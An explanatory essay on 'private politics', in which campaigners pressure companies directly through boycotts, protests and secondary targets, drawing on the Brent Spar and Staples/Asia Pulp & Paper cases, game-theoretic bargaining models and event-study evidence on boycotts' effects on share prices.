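# Movements that pressure corporations directly instead of governments

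## What private politics is and why campaigners choose it

Campaigners who object to something a company does can ask a government to forbid it, or they can pressure the company to stop. Researchers call the second approach private politics. It includes consumer boycotts, protests outside shops and head offices, shareholder resolutions, and appeals to the banks and business customers that a company depends on. A standard example is the 1995 dispute between Shell and Greenpeace over the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy.

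The Brent Spar was a floating steel tank, 147 metres tall, in the Brent oilfield east of Shetland. After a pipeline made it redundant, Shell UK obtained a British government licence to sink it in the Atlantic, in water about 2,500 metres deep. Greenpeace wanted it dismantled on land, which by its account would have cost about £41 million, compared with about £19 million for sinking it. On 30 April 1995, fourteen activists boarded the tank with nine journalists and occupied it for three weeks while German television showed the pictures.

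By June, German drivers were avoiding Shell. *Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) reports that sales at its German stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and as much as 40 percent in some areas. Greenpeace puts the fall at 50 percent. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell fuel from city vehicles, and on 19 June the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott. The next day, after about two months of protest, Shell UK gave up the plan.

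Shell was the target of this campaign, the company that the campaigners wanted to change. Their demand was that Shell not sink the buoy. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) describes a corporate campaign as usually combining a specific demand like this with a threat, open or implied, to harm the company if its managers refuse. Shell UK's announcement of 20 June was a concession, meaning an agreement to all or part of a demand, whether or not the company later follows through.

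A company can concede without changing its mind. Shell UK's announcement, reproduced in The Independent's *Oil companies 'find themselves in an untenable position'* (1995), begins by restating the company's belief that deep-water disposal was the best option. It then attributes the reversal to other governments' objections and does not mention lost sales. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) quotes another Shell statement from the same day, which refers to intense public criticism and to politicians who were calling for boycotts. The boycott may therefore deserve less credit than it usually gets. But according to the historian Hacke (2023), Britain had notified the other governments of the plan in advance, and they reportedly raised no objection until Greenpeace began its campaign. The lost sales and the diplomatic protests both came from the same pressure,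 and the record gives no good way to tell how much each contributed to the reversal.

### The definition

The term "private politics" comes from David Baron, a political economist at Stanford University. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) applies it to "situations of conflict and their resolution without reliance on the law or government". Such conflicts are private because the parties do not rely on lawmaking or the courts, and political because people, alone or together, are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. Drivers who leave Shell over the Brent Spar are therefore taking part in private politics, unlike those who leave for cheaper petrol. The definition covers the contest for public support, the bargaining, and the maintenance of any arrangement the two sides reach.

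Public politics is the attempt to change conduct through legislation, regulation, elections or the courts. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace objected to Coca-Cola cooling its dispensing machines with hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. It could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban. Instead, as Baron recounts, it called a boycott and published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap, for people to paste onto the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

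Campaigns often combine pressure on companies with pressure on governments. Greenpeace lobbied European environment ministers over the Brent Spar while drivers boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Private politics is not new. Werner, in *Public Forces and Private Politics in American Big Business*, follows earlier scholarship in counting the Boston Tea Party as partly a protest against a corporation, the East India Company. But in recent decades campaigners have more often chosen to target companies first.

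### Why campaigners go to companies

Campaigners turned to companies partly because legislatures stopped giving them what they wanted. *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) describes American activists who concentrated on government during the wave of social regulation in the 1970s and turned to companies when that wave began to wane. According to Werner, large American companies gained power over the state between the late 1970s and 2010, helped by more lobbying, more mobile capital and the decline of private-sector unions, but they also became more exposed to direct challenge from society. Abito and colleagues cite the observation that the United States had enacted no major environmental statute since 1990. Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, said, "We felt we could create more democracy in the marketplace than in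 the government."

A second reason is that production crosses borders, and a government can do little about a factory or a forest in another country. Treaties could in principle solve this, but each government is tempted to leave the effort to the others, and some of the states where the harm occurs are too weak or corrupt to enforce rules. A multinational company, by contrast, already operates on both sides of the border. Werner cautions that the evidence that globalisation has weakened regulation is mixed, and some scholars argue that it led certain states to tighten their rules.

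Campaigners also have fewer people to persuade at a company. A bill needs a majority to pass and an agency to enforce it, and the companies it would bind can lobby against it at every stage. Shell's executives were able to abandon their plan in a day. At a large enough company, a decision by a few managers can have about as wide an effect as a law. Abito and colleagues cite an estimate that Walmart, with more than 10,000 Chinese suppliers, would be China's eighth-largest trading partner if it were a country.

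A company's brand also matters, because most campaigns do their damage through reputation, and a company with a good name has something to lose. Baron lists four conditions that make a target vulnerable: it sells to the public, its customers can easily switch to a rival, its operations do visible harm, and it works in several countries, so that people in one can punish it for what it does in another. Shell met all four. Petrol is much the same from one station to the next, and German drivers could punish Shell's German business for a decision taken in Britain. An assistant to BP's chief executive said that because prices differ so little, drivers choose partly by what they think of the company.

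A boycott threat can fail even when customers can easily switch brands. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott. He argued that because Black Americans bought 15 percent of its output, Black-owned businesses should get 15 percent of its bank deposits, wholesale distributorships and purchases. Jackson never got the agreement. The company could defend its record on minority employment and had good relations with Black leaders in its home city of St. Louis, and it sent an executive to hold press conferences in the cities where Jackson spoke.

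As Baron remarks, people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and a complete record would probably show that most fail. But a count of failures would understate the influence of campaigns, because some companies change their conduct early to avoid becoming targets. Brent Spar shows what private politics can do under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence of how campaigns usually turn out.

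### How pressure reaches a company

A company depends on several groups of people and firms, each of which can withhold something the company needs. A boycott by shoppers is the most visible example.

- Consumers can stop buying, as German drivers did.
- Business buyers can drop a supplier. This route reaches companies that sell nothing to the public, such as producers of timber or palm oil, and a single large customer may count for more than thousands of shoppers.
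- Lenders can refuse credit and insurers can refuse cover. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup from 2000 to 2004 because the bank financed companies engaged in destructive mining and logging. Students cut up their Citibank cards and protesters picketed the homes of senior executives, as Egorov and Harstad relate, and in the end the campaign succeeded.
- Shareholders can put a resolution to the annual meeting. One such resolution asked BP to phase out oil and gas production; it won only 7 percent of the vote but drew a good deal of public attention. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, describe how the animal rights group PETA buys shares in restaurant chains so that it can threaten a resolution if private talks fail.
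- Advertisers can withdraw their spending. The threat is greatest for newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms, which may earn more from advertisers than from their audiences.
- Employees can protest, refuse work or leave. On 22 May 1995 the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board expressed "concern and outrage" at the plan to sink the Brent Spar, weeks before the company gave in. A damaged reputation also makes it harder to recruit.

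Several of these routes use a secondary target, a company that campaigners press because it buys from, lends to, insures, supplies or advertises with the company whose conduct is at issue. Campaigners pressed the office supplies chain Staples, for example, because its supplier Asia Pulp & Paper was accused of clearing forest in Indonesia. Few shoppers know the name of a pulp producer, but Staples has shops that protesters can stand outside. Baron and colleagues report that Staples stopped buying from the producer and resumed only after the producer agreed to a forest preservation pledge, and that the Rainforest Action Network kept protesting at Staples stores even then. According to Baron, campaigners developed this method because some companies were too costly to target or had too little to fear from a direct campaign. The method still does not reach every company.

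### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When a company gives in, campaigners and newspapers call it a victory. That can mean a concession, a changed practice at the company, a change across the industry, or less harm in the world. Each can occur without the next, so each needs its own evidence. A concession is a statement by the company, which anyone can check the day it is made. Whether the practice changes depends on what the company does afterwards, perhaps years later, when fewer people are watching. Change across the industry depends on competitors, who may have promised nothing. Harm falls only if the demand was a good one and whatever replaces the old practice is better. Research on these outcomes has been uneven. *Private Politics Daily* (2016) observes that studies of private politics have looked mainly at the financial effects of boycotts on companies and at whether companies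 comply with activists' demands.

The Brent Spar campaign achieved the four outcomes to very different degrees. Shell conceded on 20 June 1995, and its practice changed too, though slowly. It moored the buoy in a Norwegian fjord, decided in January 1998 to reuse it, and finished making it part of a quay in 1999. Many concessions never lead to a change in practice. Abito and colleagues point out that an agreement without legal force has to be self-enforcing, for instance because campaigners could credibly start again. Shell's concession also covered only one buoy. Shell has since written that the dispute damaged its reputation and taught it to change how it operates everywhere, yet in 2019 Greenpeace activists boarded platforms in the same oilfield over the company's plan to leave parts of other old structures in place.

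Change across the industry came through governments. Sinking the buoy would have cost less than half as much as dismantling it, according to Greenpeace, so other oil companies still had a financial reason to dump their installations after Shell's promise. In 1998 the OSPAR Commission, through which governments protect the north-east Atlantic, adopted a rule that prohibits dumping disused offshore installations or leaving them in place, with exceptions for certain very heavy structures built before 1999. According to OSPAR's *Disposal of Disused Offshore Installations* (2025), operators have since decommissioned about 140 installations, and governments have granted only 10 exemptions from full removal. The Environment & Society Portal's *Brent Spar Campaign* credits the campaign with a strong influence on the ban, which seems fair. But the ban itself was public politics, so it would be wrong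 to credit the boycott alone with cleaning up the industry.

The evidence on harm is the most awkward for the campaign. Soon after Shell gave in, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the buoy would probably have had minimal environmental effect, and some scientists thought disposal on land was riskier. Fisheries Research Services' *Case Study* reports that a group of independent experts later judged the likely effect negligible. Fisheries Research Services was hardly neutral, since it had surveyed the disposal sites with Shell. The official assessment also had faults. In 1996 Times Higher Education reported that an independent scientific inquiry had found that officials and consultants had not fully appreciated the nature of the deep ocean.

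Greenpeace got important facts wrong in its campaign against Shell. Four days before Shell gave in, Greenpeace claimed that the buoy still held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell put the figure at about 100 tonnes, and in September Greenpeace admitted its error and apologised. Gage and Gordon write in *Sound bites, science and the Brent Spar* that for much of the campaign the press and Greenpeace, in its sound bites, also confused the North Sea with the Atlantic, where Shell meant to sink the buoy.

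Greenpeace's better argument was that sinking the Brent Spar could lead to many more sinkings, since by its count Shell had some 400 other platforms in the North Sea to scrap eventually. A finding that one buoy would have done little damage does not show how much hundreds of structures would have done. If the campaign reduced harm, it probably did so almost entirely through the 1998 ban rather than by stopping this one sinking. Abito and colleagues leave open whether corporate campaigns make society better off in general, because activists may care about one harm far more than the public does and may push companies to spend too much on it.

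Most of this research concerns companies that sell petrol, clothes, food, timber or loans, and it is unclear how far it applies to artificial intelligence. A few frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide how to build the most capable general AI models, and campaigners have begun to press them directly. Having so few people to persuade ought to help, but Egorov and Harstad (2018), in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, expect boycotts to be rare, and rarely successful, where customers have few alternatives.

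## How a company decides whether to give in

Economists who model private politics start from the rule that a company concedes when it would lose more by resisting. The company weighs what the campaign can take away, such as sales, staff or goodwill, against the profit it would lose by changing its practice. Neither loss depends much on who is right about the harm, which helps explain how Shell could abandon its plan for the Brent Spar while still insisting that the plan was best.

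Giving in was easy for Staples when it dropped Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), the supplier accused of clearing Indonesian forest, in February 2008. According to Butler (2008), in *Staples dumps Asia Pulp & Paper over its destruction of virgin rainforests*, APP provided only about 9 percent of the stock that Staples sold under its own name, and Staples could buy paper elsewhere. Staples called the connection a "great peril to our brand." APP had less reason to give in because it made up for the lost Western orders by selling more in the Middle East, India and Bangladesh, where buyers worried less about forests. It did not promise to stop clearing rainforest until February 2013.

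### Which companies activists choose and what they demand

The rule takes the campaign as given, but activists decide whom to pressure and how hard. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model that decision. An activist makes the company a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which consists of a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses, and a reward if it agrees. The reward might be public praise or an endorsement. The company agrees if

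profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − threatened harm

Suppose a company earns £100 million a year, and meeting an activist's demand would cut that to £92 million. Threatening the company with a £5 million loss is not enough on its own. If the activist also offers a reward worth £3 million, the company earns £95 million whether it gives in or refuses, so the offer is just good enough.

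The activist does not know whether the company will reason like this. With probability p, the company is responsive and follows the rule. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses whatever the terms. The activist spends resources on the reward only if the company concedes, and on the harm only if it refuses. Threats therefore require fewer resources on average when the company is likely to give in. In the simplest version of the model, the best ratio of reward to harm is (1−p)β/(pα), where α measures the resources needed to provide rewards and β those needed to inflict harm. If α and β are equal and the company is 80 percent likely to be responsive, the activist should threaten four times as much harm as it offers in reward. At 20 percent, it should offer four times as much reward as it threatens in harm.

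The size of the demand also depends on the target. If α and β are equal, an activist should ask for two and a half times as much change from a company that is 80 percent likely to be responsive as from one that is 50 percent likely. If each step of change costs the company twice as much, the best demand shrinks to a quarter, because it is worth applying only half the pressure and a given amount of pressure produces half as much change.

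Activists should prefer companies that are likely to yield, which may not be the ones that do the most harm, and issues on which the public already agrees with them. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (Abito, Diermeier and Besanko, 2019) similarly finds that activists choosing between companies in different industries tend to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one that is more sensitive about its reputation. This preference explains the use of secondary targets like Staples.

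E4S's *Reimagining managerial practices* summarises a study by Amer and Bonardi of Britain's 350 largest companies over ten years. The study found that environmental activists targeted the most visible companies, and that the environmental performance of the companies they criticised had improved significantly two years later. This supports the model only in part, because visible companies are not necessarily responsive.

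Baron and Diermeier give another reason why campaigns threaten more often than they reward. A reward makes the objectionable business more profitable, which may attract more investment into it, whereas a threat makes it less profitable and may discourage investment.

### Changing early, and fighting back

A company that expects a campaign can change its practice before anyone demands it. To avoid the campaign, it has to change enough that campaigning is no longer worth the activist's effort. In the simplest version of Baron and Diermeier's model, that means making a fraction p/2 of the change the activist would have demanded, where p is the probability that the company is responsive. A company that is 80 percent likely to be responsive could therefore avoid a campaign by making 40 percent of that change.

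If a company gives in, the activist may treat the improvement as the new starting point and campaign again. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it has little reason to move first. A lone target will therefore change early only if the activist has a reputation for leaving companies alone once they have improved. Such arrangements do not always last. Baron and colleagues describe how PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare policies for nine years, then stopped in 2009 because it thought the company was falling behind rivals such as Burger King and Wendy's.

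A company is more likely to change early when the activist has several companies to choose from. Each company then only needs to look better than its rivals, and if they compete in the same market, this leads to a race to the top. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which companies bid to avoid a campaign by changing their practices. An activist with the resources for only one campaign can therefore change a whole industry. The companies would do better to agree on a common, more modest standard, and some industries have tried. When supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification body, pressured the American timber industry, its trade association led the creation of a rival scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

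Amer and Bonardi argue that a campaign should do more to change an industry's practices if companies act in anticipation of it than if they act only to stop an attack. They add that researchers have mostly studied companies already under attack.

Companies can also fight. In an extension of the model, the chance that a campaign succeeds is θh/(θh+f), where h is the harm the activist threatens, θ is public support for the campaign and f is how hard the company fights back. Whether the company fights depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. If the activist cannot commit to its original demand, it will ask for as much as it can get once it has won, so even a responsive company does better to resist. If the activist can commit, a responsive company gives in at once and only recalcitrant ones fight, which gives activists a practical reason to keep their word.

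A company also has a reason to refuse even a demand it could easily meet. If it shows itself to be soft, it can expect larger demands and heavier threats, so soft companies have an incentive to imitate tough ones.

### A boycott as a war of attrition

Baron and Diermeier's basic model has no room for a boycott that drags on while both sides lose money. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, treat a boycott as a war of attrition, a contest that each side tries to win by outlasting the other. Neither side knows how long the other can last. At any moment the company may concede or the activist may give up, and whichever happens first ends the boycott. A fuller version of the model adds a regulator. The two-player version uses these quantities:

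- c is the company's cost of conceding, counted per year.
- b is the activist's yearly benefit if the company concedes.
- l is the activist's yearly loss from giving up, for instance in credibility with its supporters.
- r is the discount rate. At r = 0.1, a payment of £1 every year for ever is worth £10 today.
- λF and λA measure how cheaply the firm and the activist bear the boycott. A company with a high λF barely notices it.

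The company concedes at rate φ and the activist gives up at rate ρ. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance in any one year that the boycott is still running. The two rates are

φ = 1 / (c · λF · (1 + ρ/r))

ρ = 1 / (λA · (l + φ · (b + l)/r))

In the first formula, c · (1 + ρ/r) is what the company gains by holding out a little longer. The company saves c while it waits, and there is a chance ρ that the activist quits, in which case the company saves c every year from then on, which is worth c/r today. The more the company gains by waiting, the more slowly it concedes. The second formula works the same way for the activist. By carrying on, the activist postpones the loss l and has a chance φ of a victory that brings b every year and spares it l.

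The rate at which the company gives in, φ, and the rate at which the activist quits, ρ, depend on each other. If the company thinks the activist is about to quit, it has more reason to wait, which lowers the activist's hopes and makes quitting even more likely. The boycott succeeds if the company gives in first, which happens with probability φ/(φ+ρ).

Suppose r = 0.1, b = 1, l = 0.5 and λA = 5, and the company has c = 1 and λF = 5. Both rates are then 0.1, so the boycott is as likely to succeed as to fail. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

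| Situation | c | λF | λA | φ | ρ | Chance of success | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 50% | 5 |
| Costlier demand | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 1% | 3 |
| Costlier demand, more damaging boycott | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.200 | 14% | 4 |
| Costlier demand, more durable campaign | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0.013 | 0.058 | 18% | 14 |

Raising c from 1 to 10 represents a costlier demand. Activists might go from asking a retailer to find another supplier to asking a company to close its main line of business, and some demands on AI developers come close to that. The chance of success drops from 50 percent to about 1 percent, partly because the company resists more stubbornly and partly because the activists see this and quit sooner.

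Lowering λF from 5 to 1 makes the boycott five times as costly to the company. This could happen if rival brands became easier to find or large business customers joined in. The change raises the chance of success only to about 14 percent. In the first formula, c and λF appear only as a product, so a demand that costs ten times as much needs a boycott that hurts ten times as much to restore even odds. Activists can often reduce their demand more easily than they can increase the boycott's damage. Halving the starting demand, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance of success from 50 to about 87 percent.

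In the last row of the table, the company's situation is unchanged, but the activist's cost of sustaining the campaign falls to a fifth. A group might do this by finding a patient donor or by asking supporters for something easy, such as buying petrol across the road. The chance of success rises to about 18 percent, slightly higher than with the more damaging boycott, but the average contest lasts 14 years.

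The inputs are invented, so the percentages illustrate how the model works and do not forecast any real campaign. Still, the model fits the paper dispute fairly well. Staples had a low c because it could replace APP, and a low λF because it had a brand to protect. APP had a higher c because it relied on natural forest for pulp, and a high λF because it had customers in Asia and the Middle East. Staples gave in years before APP did. Environmental Paper Network's *Forest Advocates to Staples* says that before APP announced its new forest policy, dozens of major customers had dropped it and it had begun to lose a significant part of its market because of the campaigns. This is the campaigners' own account, but it is consistent with the model, in which APP would give in once the boycott became too expensive to endure.

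Activists who can estimate their odds will seldom start a boycott with a 1 percent chance of success. The boycotts that do take place will tend to target vulnerable companies and make demands they can afford to meet, so the success rate of past boycotts would overstate how well boycotts could work against other companies or for other demands.

### Confrontational and cooperative groups

Movements usually contain several groups. Confrontational groups threaten a company with harm, while cooperative groups offer it expertise or an endorsement. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models what happens when both kinds are present and companies compete to work with the cooperative group.

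In a later version by Baron and colleagues, the cooperative group can partner with only one of two companies, and the confrontational group then campaigns against the other. The companies bid for the partnership by offering to change their practices. If the endorsement is worth $20 to a company and the campaign would cost it $30, it will offer changes costing up to $50. If the campaign would cost it $45, it will offer up to $65. The cooperative group therefore gets more from its partner when the confrontational group is more dangerous, even though it threatens nobody itself. A company that wins with a $50 offer is still $30 worse off after collecting the endorsement, the same amount it would have lost from the campaign.

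The company each group chooses depends on how strong the threat is. Baron finds that if companies would refuse the confrontational group's demand, the cooperative group picks a socially responsible company and the confrontational group campaigns against one that cares only about profit. If the threat is strong enough that either kind of company would give in, the cooperative group has no reason to prefer one.

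Baron and colleagues ran an online experiment based on their version of the model and obtained 837 usable responses. Participants played an activist group or a company in an invented dispute over internet privacy. Those playing companies offered more as the threatened harm rose, as the model predicts, but on average they offered $8 to $14 less than it predicts. Of those playing the cooperative group, 69 percent chose the company that already had a basic privacy policy, even though both companies' offers were drawn from the same random distribution. Those playing the confrontational group also spent less on campaigns against that company when they could set the amounts separately. A record of self-regulation thus gave a company some protection from both groups. However, participants earned only $1.00 to $1.50 for a few minutes' play and may not behave like executives or professional campaigners.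 The researchers presented the experiment as a way to measure this favouritism, not as a test of the theory.

If a cooperative group benefits from another group's threats, it has a reason to help pay for them. In a laboratory experiment, half of the participants playing the cooperative group gave $10 to the confrontational group's campaign, another 17 percent gave $20, and about a third gave nothing. Outside the laboratory, a donor can fund both kinds of group without the groups speaking to each other. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, an American grant-maker, gave $97,000 to the confrontational Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, which advises companies such as Walmart.

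Sociologists had already described something similar, the radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group affects how well a more moderate group does. The extreme group can help by giving the moderate group more leverage over the target, as in Baron's model, or by making it look more reasonable. It can also hurt the moderate group if the public or the company comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

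Baron and colleagues offer Staples as an example. In March 2014, a year after APP announced its forest policy, Staples began buying from APP again. PrintWeek's *Does progress mean it's time to allow APP in from the cold?* reports that Staples started with two products from a single mill and said it would follow APP's progress through independent observers, including Greenpeace. The Rainforest Action Network protested at a Staples store in El Cerrito, California. Baron and colleagues think this pressure made Greenpeace a more attractive partner and gave it more bargaining power with Staples.

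The record supports that reading only weakly. Staples announced its arrangement before the protest, so the protest cannot have produced it, although Staples may well have anticipated trouble. The two groups also held similar positions. Both had endorsed the same list of performance targets for APP, and they disagreed mainly about timing. Rainforest Action Network's *STAPLES* argues that companies carry out their promises more thoroughly when the reward comes after independent verification, but it also credits Staples with writing environmental conditions into the contract and starting small. Greenpeace had campaigned against APP for years and was hardly a moderate group. It told PrintWeek that any company returning to APP should make its purchases conditional on continued progress, and later said that it never endorses individual companies.

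The protest also shows that working with one group does not always protect a company from another, as Baron and colleagues acknowledge. Walmart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund gave it some protection on environmental issues, but union-backed groups kept campaigning against its labour practices. While PETA was cooperating with McDonald's, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two of the company's outlets in California.

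There is better evidence that extreme groups make moderate ones look reasonable, but it comes from studying the public, not companies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. Support for the moderate group was higher when the first group used radical tactics such as property destruction. In the experiment on climate activism, it rose slightly, from an average of about 69 to 73. Radical aims without radical tactics had no clear effect on support, and the radical groups themselves became less popular. The researchers note that reading the two descriptions one after the other may favour a contrast between them.

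*The Radical Flank Revisited*, by Grandy and Hiatt, describes research on how radical flanks affect companies as "still in its infancy". Their study covers the licensing of American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. According to Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, a radical flank helped activists achieve some of their goals where government agencies had wide discretion, but agencies with little discretion were less responsive. Because officials made these decisions, the result may not apply to companies, though executives usually do have a good deal of discretion.

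### What the models leave out

In these models, the company is a single decision-maker that cares about profit. Real managers have their own values. Some agree with the campaigners and welcome an excuse to act, while others would rather lose money than be seen to give in. Baron and Diermeier allow for stubbornness by assuming that some companies refuse every demand, but their model does not explain why they do. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, the "self-regulating" company's mission includes privacy, yet in the model it bargains exactly as its profit-seeking rival does.

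Managers also disagree with one another, which no value of c or λF captures. During the Brent Spar dispute, the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board condemned a plan that Shell UK was still defending, and the German business was the one losing customers. A campaign can succeed by strengthening one side of such a disagreement, even if the company as a whole could have afforded to hold out.

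In Egorov and Harstad's two-player boycott model, a concession ends the contest for good, but actual concessions are often reversible. Staples stopped buying from APP and later resumed, and the Rainforest Action Network doubted APP's new policy because APP had broken earlier promises. If a company can concede now and return to its old practice later, conceding costs it less than c and the activist gains less than b, so some hollow promises would count as victories in the model.

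Campaigns also recur, and each one changes the conditions for the next. Baron and Diermeier partly address this, since the activist in their model keeps its promises so that companies will believe it in future campaigns. *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* goes further by modeling a company and an activist over an unlimited period. As the company's reputation improves, it may "coast on its reputation" and do less to reduce the harm. A company that has won praise for giving in may then need fresh criticism to keep improving.

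## What boycotts and protests do to companies

A boycott is meant to cut sales so much that managers give up the disputed practice. Something like this happened at Shell's German petrol stations in June 1995, but it seems to be unusual. Brayden King, a Northwestern University management professor who studies US boycotts, says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that "the typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue."

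UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) reports that researchers have found little evidence that boycotts impose lasting economic costs on companies. One reason is that people who denounce a company in public may keep buying from it out of habit. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King describes consumers as having an "empowered voice but weak behavioral will." Another is that boycotters may never have been customers. PETA supporters who boycott KFC, for example, were probably not buying much fried chicken. The UT News article adds that organisers usually care more about publicising a practice than about reducing profits.

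Companies sometimes give in to boycotts that barely affect their sales, so the pressure must also reach them in other ways. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes market disruption, which harms a company's sales, share price or access to resources, from mediated disruption, which harms its image through third parties, usually the news media.

In 1997, the National Hispanic Media Coalition called a boycott of Disney over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but local politicians endorsed the boycott, national newspapers covered it, and Disney's executives had to defend their hiring policies in public. King estimates that the continuing coverage pushed the share price about 3.5 percent below its expected level. Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top positions, and the coalition ended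 the boycott.

### Share prices

King's research assistants searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Wall Street Journal*, *Chicago Tribune* and *Los Angeles Times* for boycotts of publicly traded companies that began in the United States between 1990 and 2005. They found 133 boycotts, some with several targets, for a total of 189 targets. King had enough data to analyse 177 of them. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent and the environment at 11 percent.

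King measured market disruption with an event study, a method from finance that compares a share's actual return with the return that its past behaviour would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b describe how the share moved with the market over the previous 239 days. If a is 0 and b is 1.2, the share should rise 0.6 percent when the market rises 0.5 percent on the day the boycott is announced. If the share rises only 0.1 percent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percent. King added the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after, leaving out cases in which the company had other important news at the same time, such as an earnings report.

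On average, the targets' shares ended the two days 0.46 percent below their expected level, a loss of $46 million for a company worth $10 billion. Reactions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, so many targets' shares probably rose. King reports the average fall as statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But a rough calculation from the published figures puts it about 1.7 standard errors below zero, which is significant at that level only if one tests for a fall and ignores the possibility of a rise.

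King tested the size of the sponsoring group, public demonstrations and celebrity support, and found that none had a measurable effect on this first reaction. The company's characteristics mattered more. Large companies lost more, and companies with plenty of spare cash lost less. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies did about 2.6 percentage points better than unranked ones. King thinks some companies may even gain at first, because a boycott can draw investors' attention to a cost-saving practice that they like, even though activists object to it.

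That protection weakened if the story stayed in the news. Each earlier article made the share-price reaction to a new day of coverage about 0.7 percentage points worse. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) overstates this result by describing it as an average fall of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. With other factors at their average values, King's model predicts a rise of 0.37 percent on a new day of coverage, and it predicts a fall only as articles accumulate.

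Falls in share price also seem to increase news coverage, though the evidence for this is weaker. An initial fall of one percentage point was associated with about 10 percent more coverage later, but the result was not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.08).

The effect of a boycott is hard to separate from the effect of the accusation behind it. In 1996 the National Organization for Women and Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Mitsubishi after it emerged that the company had tolerated sexual harassment. An accusation that serious can attract reporters, worry investors and persuade managers to act even without a boycott. King controls for the general type of grievance, but not for how serious or well documented it was.

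King and the sociologist Sarah Soule found a similar pattern for protests in general. They examined 342 protests against publicly traded companies that the *New York Times* had covered over 28 years, according to BYU News' *BYU study*. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4 to 1.0 percent. The lower figure excludes protests that coincided with other major company news, so it is probably the better estimate. Each paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of 0.1 percent. Protests did more damage when they concerned labour or consumer issues, or targeted companies that the press had rarely covered before.

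The number of protesters, the number of sponsoring organisations and the addition of a boycott made no detectable difference to how investors reacted. King concluded that investors were responding to new information about the company, because otherwise they would have reacted more strongly when a boycott directly threatened its revenue. But most of these protests were small, with an average of about 90 people, so a march of 50,000 could still have more effect than a picket of 50.

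Both studies measure what investors expected over days or weeks, and investors can be wrong. A share price that falls over two days may recover by the end of the month, so these results are consistent with the lack of evidence for lasting economic costs.

### Coverage and concessions

Campaigners had little influence over the first share-price reaction but more over how long press coverage lasted. In King's boycott study, organisations with 4,000 or more members got over ten times as much follow-up coverage as informal groups, and those with 50 to 399 members got nearly four times as much. The estimates are too imprecise to show that large organisations did better than small ones, but both did better than informal groups. King suggests that reporters already know the established organisations, which may also have better press officers. Celebrity support nearly quadrupled the coverage. Demonstrations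 also increased coverage, at least after King accounted for the target's characteristics.

Newspapers also wrote more about boycotts of large companies and of the most admired ones. A company's good reputation calmed investors at first, but it also made the accusation more newsworthy.

All these multiples apply to very small numbers. The average target received 0.59 further articles across five newspapers over six months, and no target received more than six. For most of these companies, mediated disruption consisted of a single national news story.

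Media coverage appears to help campaigners win. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that boycotted companies were more likely to concede when the boycott received a lot of media attention, and that this attention had more effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. The size of the share-price reaction did not predict concessions.

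The 2011 study repeated the test with less clear results. Coverage again predicted concessions. King writes that the effect of a falling share price became negligible once coverage was included, but the estimate was 0.10 both before and after, and only its statistical significance changed. The evidence supports a role for coverage but does not rule out one for the share price. Small organisations won concessions less often than large ones, even with the same amount of coverage. Boycotts of several companies at once also succeeded less often, perhaps because each company could wait for another to concede first.

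About a quarter of the boycotts in this research won a concession. King counts a concession when a company publicly acknowledges the boycotters' concerns and promises to meet their demands within six months. In 2001, for example, Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 percent increase in its spending with minority businesses. By King's definition, the campaign against Asia Pulp & Paper would count as a failure because the company held out for years.

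The one-quarter figure covers only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Since coverage predicts concessions, unreported boycotts presumably succeeded less often, so a group planning a boycott should not assume a one-in-four chance of success. King defends the sample by arguing that unreported boycotts have little chance of disrupting a company, which is reasonable in a study of disruption.

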